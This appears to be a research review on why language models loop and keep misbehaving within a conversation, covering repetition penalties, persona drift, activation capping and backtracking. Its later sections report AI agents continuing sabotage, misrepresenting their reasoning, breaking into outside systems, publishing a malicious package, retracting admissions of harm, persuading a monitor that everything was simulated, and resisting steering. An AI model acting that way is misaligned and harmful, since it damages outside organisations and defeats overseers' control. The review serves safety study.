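FTPO also needs a model that loops often enough to supply training examples. For Gemma 4 E4B, the same procedure yielded only 2,080 pairs. Training on them removed four loops from the 96 test runs and introduced four others, leaving the total at 18. The three-neuron edit had reduced the total to 2, although Lazaridis and colleagues chose that edit using similar prompts. FTPO is the stronger choice when looping is common and varied, and a neuron edit may be enough for a narrow task with few available examples.

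### Penalties during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Developers can subtract a penalty for repetition from the reward. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, uses a simple formula:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\left(1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct 3-grams}}{\text{total number of 3-grams}}\right)$$

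If an answer repeats a ten-token phrase for 1,000 tokens, it contains 998 3-grams but at most ten distinct ones, so it loses 0.99 points. The formula also penalises an ordinary derivation that keeps using the same expression. *HAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason concisely, tested a similar 3-gram penalty. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% on grade-school mathematics, 8% on harder problems and 9% on competition problems. The paper suggests longer sequences and a weaker penalty.

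Penalties can also ignore mild repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies its penalty only when the share of repeated sequences exceeds a threshold. *NPG-Muse* (2025) deducts a fixed amount whenever it detects repetition in the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can encourage loops if the reward favours long reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. Adding an n-gram penalty made the reasoning shorter and improved test results. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens, probably because a penalty on the whole answer also discourages any good reasoning before the loop.

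After preference training, Liquid AI trained its 1.2B model with reinforcement learning and used an n-gram penalty early in that stage. The share of looping answers fell from 4.3% to 0.36% during the stage. The company didn't report a run without the penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from rewarding correct answers. But reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often as a version that had received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

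A model can avoid an n-gram penalty by rewording the same idea, just as it can escape an n-gram detector. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalizes repeated answers instead of repeated wording. The model gets several attempts at a problem, and the penalty grows as the number of different answers falls relative to the number of attempts. Giving the same wrong answer five times earns the largest penalty, even if the model explains it differently each time. This teaches the model to try something else after a failure, but it works only where a program can compare the answers.

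### Making the next step easier to learn

If loops begin because a model can't identify the right step, penalising repetition suppresses them without fixing the cause. Pipis and colleagues suggest changing the reasoning traces that small models learn from. Their graph experiments give some idea of which changes would help.

Removing looping traces from the training data should make loops easier to escape, but it isn't enough to prevent them, since the graph models looped even when trained without such traces.

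Training data can also include failed attempts. On the graph with one hard step, Pipis and colleagues let the training walks sometimes take a wrong path, return to the start and try again. At a temperature of 1, the trained model reached the goal in 72% of tests, compared with about 20% for a model whose training walks never left the right path. It still needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would need 25. With greedy decoding it hardly ever succeeded, because it had not learned to recognise the right path and returning to the start remained more likely than any single path.

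When the training walks favoured untried paths, the model stopped looping under greedy decoding, though no step in that setting was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues propose a similar bias for reasoning traces, making new approaches more likely whenever a trace returns to the same decision. This would teach the model to try something else after its first failed attempt. It would be harder with real traces, because two differently worded passages can be the same attempt, and someone would have to identify the repeats.

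Pipis and colleagues' most direct proposal for removing the cause is to add a brief hint to the teacher's trace wherever the student's loss is high. In the earlier calculation, a hint that narrowed five candidate steps to two would be enough to end the loop, although the model might still take the wrong step. They haven't tested this proposal. The student would also have to write such hints itself when it solves a new problem, so the hints would help only if they were easier to learn than the steps they lead to.

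## Misaligned behaviour that persists within a conversation

Misaligned behaviour is conduct that a model's developers or users don't want, such as deceiving someone or attacking another company's computers. A model that begins to behave this way sometimes carries on for the rest of the conversation. This is a fixation, but it is rarely a loop, because every step can use new words and new actions. There are three main explanations:

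- **Imitation.** The model's earlier acts are in its context, and it continues the pattern, much as it continues repeated text.
- **A persona.** Something in the conversation brings about an internal state, such as playing a certain character, and that state shapes each reply. The model has to rebuild the state from the context at every step.
- **A trained disposition.** Training has made the model inclined to act this way, so it would do the same in a fresh conversation about a similar task.

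In the formula $g = b + rn$, a disposition is part of the standing bias $b$, and imitation is the term $rn$, which grows with the number of earlier acts. A user's message that sets up a persona might shift $b$ for as long as it stays in the context, and the model's own replies in character might strengthen the persona through $rn$ as they accumulate.

Four tests help to separate the explanations:

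| Test | Imitation predicts | A persona predicts | A disposition predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's bad turns with good ones | The behaviour mostly stops | It stops if those turns evoked the persona | It returns |
| Resample from one point after editing the text | The model's own earlier acts matter most | Whatever evokes the persona matters most | Earlier acts matter little |
| Clear the context | The behaviour stops | It stops until something evokes the persona again | It returns in a similar task |
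| Steer away from the persona and leave the text alone | Little changes | The behaviour stops | It may weaken |

### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence for imitation comes from unintentional mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of the seven models in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$.

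Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, either because the text got longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the new answer incorrect.

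Models also got worse after a history with no errors, so length had some effect. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect in that condition, but even they became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The experiment tests self-reinforcement directly because it varied the number of earlier errors while keeping the length of the text the same.

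Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation, and that each turn gets a fairly independent start because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect.

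It is uncertain how far this applies to misconduct, because a model can use its reasoning to justify an action it shouldn't take as well as to check a sum. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three more realistic tests for agents, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They didn't alter the histories of those runs, so self-reinforcement is only a possible explanation for these failures.

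### Inheriting a bad history

Researchers can run a similar test on misconduct by giving a model a history in which the bad behaviour has already begun. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, with four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. The institute then used another model to write the opening of a sabotage attempt, including reasoning, and had each Claude model continue from it.

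| Model | Sabotage without a bad history | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The history evidently matters, since three of the models continued the sabotage with it but hadn't sabotaged anything without it. Even with the history, though, they didn't continue in at least 93% of cases. When Mythos Preview did continue after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its visible output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what explains the difference.

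The low rates may be misleading, because a model might notice that someone else wrote its earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they had written the misaligned turns in a similar test, and Claude Opus 4.5 said it had not written 88% of them. The study had no misaligned turns that the model had written itself for comparison, so the model may deny writing any bad behaviour, including its own.

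To avoid that problem, they also used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters. They inserted reasoning that argued for the option a model normally rejects, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model continue. Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. A model's usual preference can therefore override text that appears to be its own. Across models, how well a model detected inserted text had almost no correlation with how often it resisted it, so a model can return to its usual behaviour without identifying the text as foreign.

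The risk of inheriting bad behaviour also depends strongly on the setting, according to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). In a stock-trading simulation where the goal was to maximise profit, many recent models kept to the goal under pressure but often abandoned it when their context came from a weaker agent that had already drifted. An emergency-room simulation gave different results. *Technical Report* (2025), another evaluation of goal drift, found that agents drifted more after spending longer on a different goal. This is consistent with imitation, but a longer phase also moves the original instruction further back in the text, which could also explain the drift.

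How the context presents bad behaviour matters too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed only whether the context invited the model to continue it. The invitation raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by about 30 percentage points in each of two subject areas. Exposure to harmful text alone is therefore a poor explanation. The model has to treat the text as a pattern for its next reply, and it may do this especially easily with its own earlier turns.

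### Drifting away from the assistant persona

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, obtains two contrasting groups of activations, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Researchers can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point along the vector, or suppress it by steering them in the opposite direction.

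*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and also as themselves. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average over the roles. A high position on this axis means the model is behaving as its usual assistant persona, and a low position means it has moved towards some other character.

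They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between these models and simulated users, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one discussion, Qwen came to endorse a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried.

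A low position makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. When Lu and colleagues put models into different roles and then asked a harmful question, position correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in size). The character the model adopts also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

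Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest user message affects the model's position more than its previous position does. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. If a persona kept itself going, the model's position would depend heavily on its position in the previous turn. In one conversation, Qwen started in a role that involved insider trading and gave unethical advice. As the user asked ordinary questions about how things work, it moved back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the resampled replies.

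This suggests that the user's messages sustain much of the drift. But what a user writes depends partly on the model's previous replies, so the model may contribute indirectly. A better test would be to send the same message after several different conversation histories. Until someone does this, self-reinforcement is only a possible explanation for persona drift.

Some drift could also occur because the model attends less over time to the system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given a character in the system prompt lost it within a few turns. That work attributed the loss to declining attention to the prompt, an explanation that requires neither imitation nor a new persona.

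### When two models talk to each other

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the model writes both sides and no human steers the subject. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, with no assigned task. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, so a fixation on a topic can end in something close to a tight loop.

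Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to approach from many starting points. The themes aren't harmful in themselves, but the model can pursue them instead of its task. In automated tests where Opus 4 had a specific role or task, sometimes a harmful one, it reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a slight bias towards spiritual topics grows when the model repeatedly builds on its own output. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the first message is spiritual and each reply contains 1.2 times as much spiritual content as the message before. The share would reach 7% after seven replies, 12% after ten and 77% after twenty. If each reply contained 0.9 times as much, the topic would fade.

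Differences between models support the idea of an initial bias. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that when copies of a model talk to each other, their conversations start in a region shared by all models and gradually move to one characteristic of that model. This happened across topics, roles and random seeds. In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, the most common main topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%).

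The gradual change also suggests that the accumulated text matters, but Anthropic's original experiment didn't test this. Testing it would require replacing the first twenty turns with a conversation about something else, or giving the late turns to a model with a different bias. The end state isn't inevitable, though. When Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time, it did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage.

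*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned behaviour can also spread from one model to another. The models talked while playing games that set individual gain against the common good. Imitation is one explanation for the spread, but another is that a player may have a good reason to stop cooperating with a selfish partner.

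### The security exercises of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. Over nearly 1,900 actions, its reasoning usually described the internet as a simulation.

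Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement of that kind. Part of this gap exists because the copies had to say whether the evidence looked real, while the original model ignored the question 27% of the time. But the original model also attributed 72% of the evidence to the simulation, so the context strongly affected how it interpreted what it saw.

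A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 carried on. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added clearer signs that the internet was real, and resampled. The share of continuations that acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

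The researchers suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already been doing the same thing. To test this, they inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task and varied how many of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the next action.

| Turns after the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
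| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. Of the evidence on harmful conduct, this comes closest to testing self-reinforcement. In the intervening turns, the model carries on as though the reminder didn't exist, which gives it a precedent for ignoring the reminder again. However, each extra turn also moves the reminder further from the end of the text, and models may follow recent instructions better regardless of what the later turns contain. Inserting the same number of harmless turns would show how much of the effect comes from distance alone.

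Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because other models often stopped misbehaving when they continued from the same text. Mythos 5 also did much worse than those models in simulations of a similar exercise that started with no history of bad behaviour. The next table compares the two results. Severe harm includes deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system.

| Model | Did not proceed after Mythos 5's history | Severe harm in fresh simulations |
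|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 12% |

This is good evidence that Mythos 5 had an unusually strong disposition to act this way. The absolute rates in fresh simulations are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was simulated. Whether a model stops also depends on the particular history it continues from. Opus 5 always stopped when it continued from Mythos 5's history, but almost never stopped at the equivalent point in another model's incident.

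That other incident also shows why a single transcript can mislead. The unreleased internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. When Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the attack would last about 180 more actions on average. If the chances weren't independent, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

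A disposition in the model probably explains much of why the behaviour began in these incidents, and the accumulated context made it harder to stop. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning can give a model a character that persists across contexts, rather than a collection of separate errors. Such a character would carry over into a new conversation, as the goblin habit does.

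### Why penalties on repeated tokens miss misconduct

Sampling penalties act on words, so they don't directly change the plan that misconduct usually depends on. Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying one way after another to register an account, using different names and addresses each time. A repetition penalty would have made the names it had already tried less likely. If anything, this would have made the model more likely to try something new towards the same end.

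Repetition penalties could even weaken good behaviour. If a user makes the same harmful request several times, the right response may be to refuse each time in much the same words. A repetition penalty makes repeated wording less likely, and a strong one has garbled the wording of a refusal in one Gemma 4 model.

### Limiting activations along the persona direction

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, works on the internal state instead of the words. At each token, the program measures how far the activation $h$ points along the Assistant Axis $v$, a vector of length 1, and raises that value if it has fallen below a limit $\tau$:

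$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5. The formula adds 2 to an activation whose value along the axis is 3, and leaves an activation with a value of 7 unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, including those that need no correction.

Lu and colleagues set the limit close to the assistant's typical value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based requests by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Because the requests were the same with and without capping, this is causal evidence that the persona direction affects harmful behaviour. Many failures remain, however, since a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time. Lu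 and colleagues also chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so capping may work less well on new requests.

They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages and capping on throughout. The models no longer encouraged delusions or isolation. In one case, Llama recognised signs of serious distress that it had missed before. These replays show that capping can prevent drift, but not that it can end drift already under way, because the capped model never wrote the earlier bad replies. To test that, researchers could keep the bad replies in the context and switch capping on only for the next reply. If the behaviour stopped, imitation of those replies would be a less likely explanation for it.

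Capping requires access to a model's activations, and Lu and colleagues tested it on only two open models, neither of which used reasoning. It may also have little effect on a tendency that is part of the assistant persona. Mythos 5 was carrying out an assigned technical task, the kind of work that kept the tested models closest to the assistant end of the axis.

This remedy could meet resistance, since Llama-3.3-70B occasionally recovers from off-topic steering while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model from tampering with its activations, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer, because the model cannot tell the two apart. A model in a harmful persona might treat the correction as the mistake and return to the persona. Such recoveries are rare, so this is a minor obstacle for now, but more capable models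 may resist more. Capping towards a model's normal state may provoke less resistance than steering towards an irrelevant topic, but that is untested.

### Training models to retract and restart

Another approach is to train the model to recognise its own harmful text and start again. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model can write a reset token after an unsafe passage. It then generates a new answer from the beginning, and the user sees only the text after the token. The model can reset only once, which prevents endless restarts like those in doom looping.

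The new answer was almost always safe, even though the unsafe passage stays in the context while the model writes it. The paper suggests that the passage can help the model, presumably because the reset token marks it as something to avoid, whereas simple imitation would make more unsafe text likely. This result agrees with the finding that harmful text spreads mainly when the context prompts the model to continue it.

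Restarting discards an entire 2,000-token answer even if only a 20-token sentence at the end is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) introduced BSAFE, which lets a model return to any point in its answer and replace only the part that breaks a rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by having the model name the kind of violation and the number of tokens to go back, so it doesn't have to repeat the problematic passage to identify it.

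Retraction has two limits when applied to agents. A program can delete a sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't undo publishing a package that other machines have already installed. Retraction also depends on the model recognising that something is wrong, and a model in the middle of a long task may have lost that ability. When Mythos 5 admitted under questioning that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

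### Fresh contexts, reminders and a way out

Sinha and colleagues found that models made fewer errors in the running-total task when they could see only the most recent turns. This method suits the task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first but used up the context sooner, and Qwen3's reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

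Long tasks usually need some history, so programs replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Mythos 5's run included two compactions. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its plan. It had fallen to between 5% and 25% well before the first compaction and was close to zero after it. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. A summary can evidently preserve or weaken a mistaken conclusion, perhaps depending on whether it records the evidence or only the model's interpretation.

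A safer method may be to leave the working model's context alone and have a fresh copy judge the evidence. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw one piece of evidence at a time were much better at recognising a real system. However, a monitor shouldn't read the working model's reasoning uncritically. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted the claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when it couldn't read the reasoning.

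Reminders take less effort but wear off quickly, as the momentum effect shows. Chang and colleagues found that repeating a model's system prompt was insufficient and often made matters worse, while occasional statements reinforcing the model's original traits kept it closer to its initial cooperative behaviour. Such statements don't require access to the model's activations, so they suit companies that use someone else's model.

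Some runs continue partly because the model has no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic resampled the internal research model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time when resampling began at the point where its assigned target had disappeared. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when resampling began later, after it had considered whether the internet was real. An exit therefore works best before the model has committed to another route. In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command to end it failed, and the model went on to break into another organisation's system.

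None of these measures removes a disposition. Doing that requires further training. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting this. It compared two versions of Mythos 5 that branched from the same point in training, and rated from 1 to 10 how far each bent evidence to suit its task. The average was 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version trained on more of these tasks. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.
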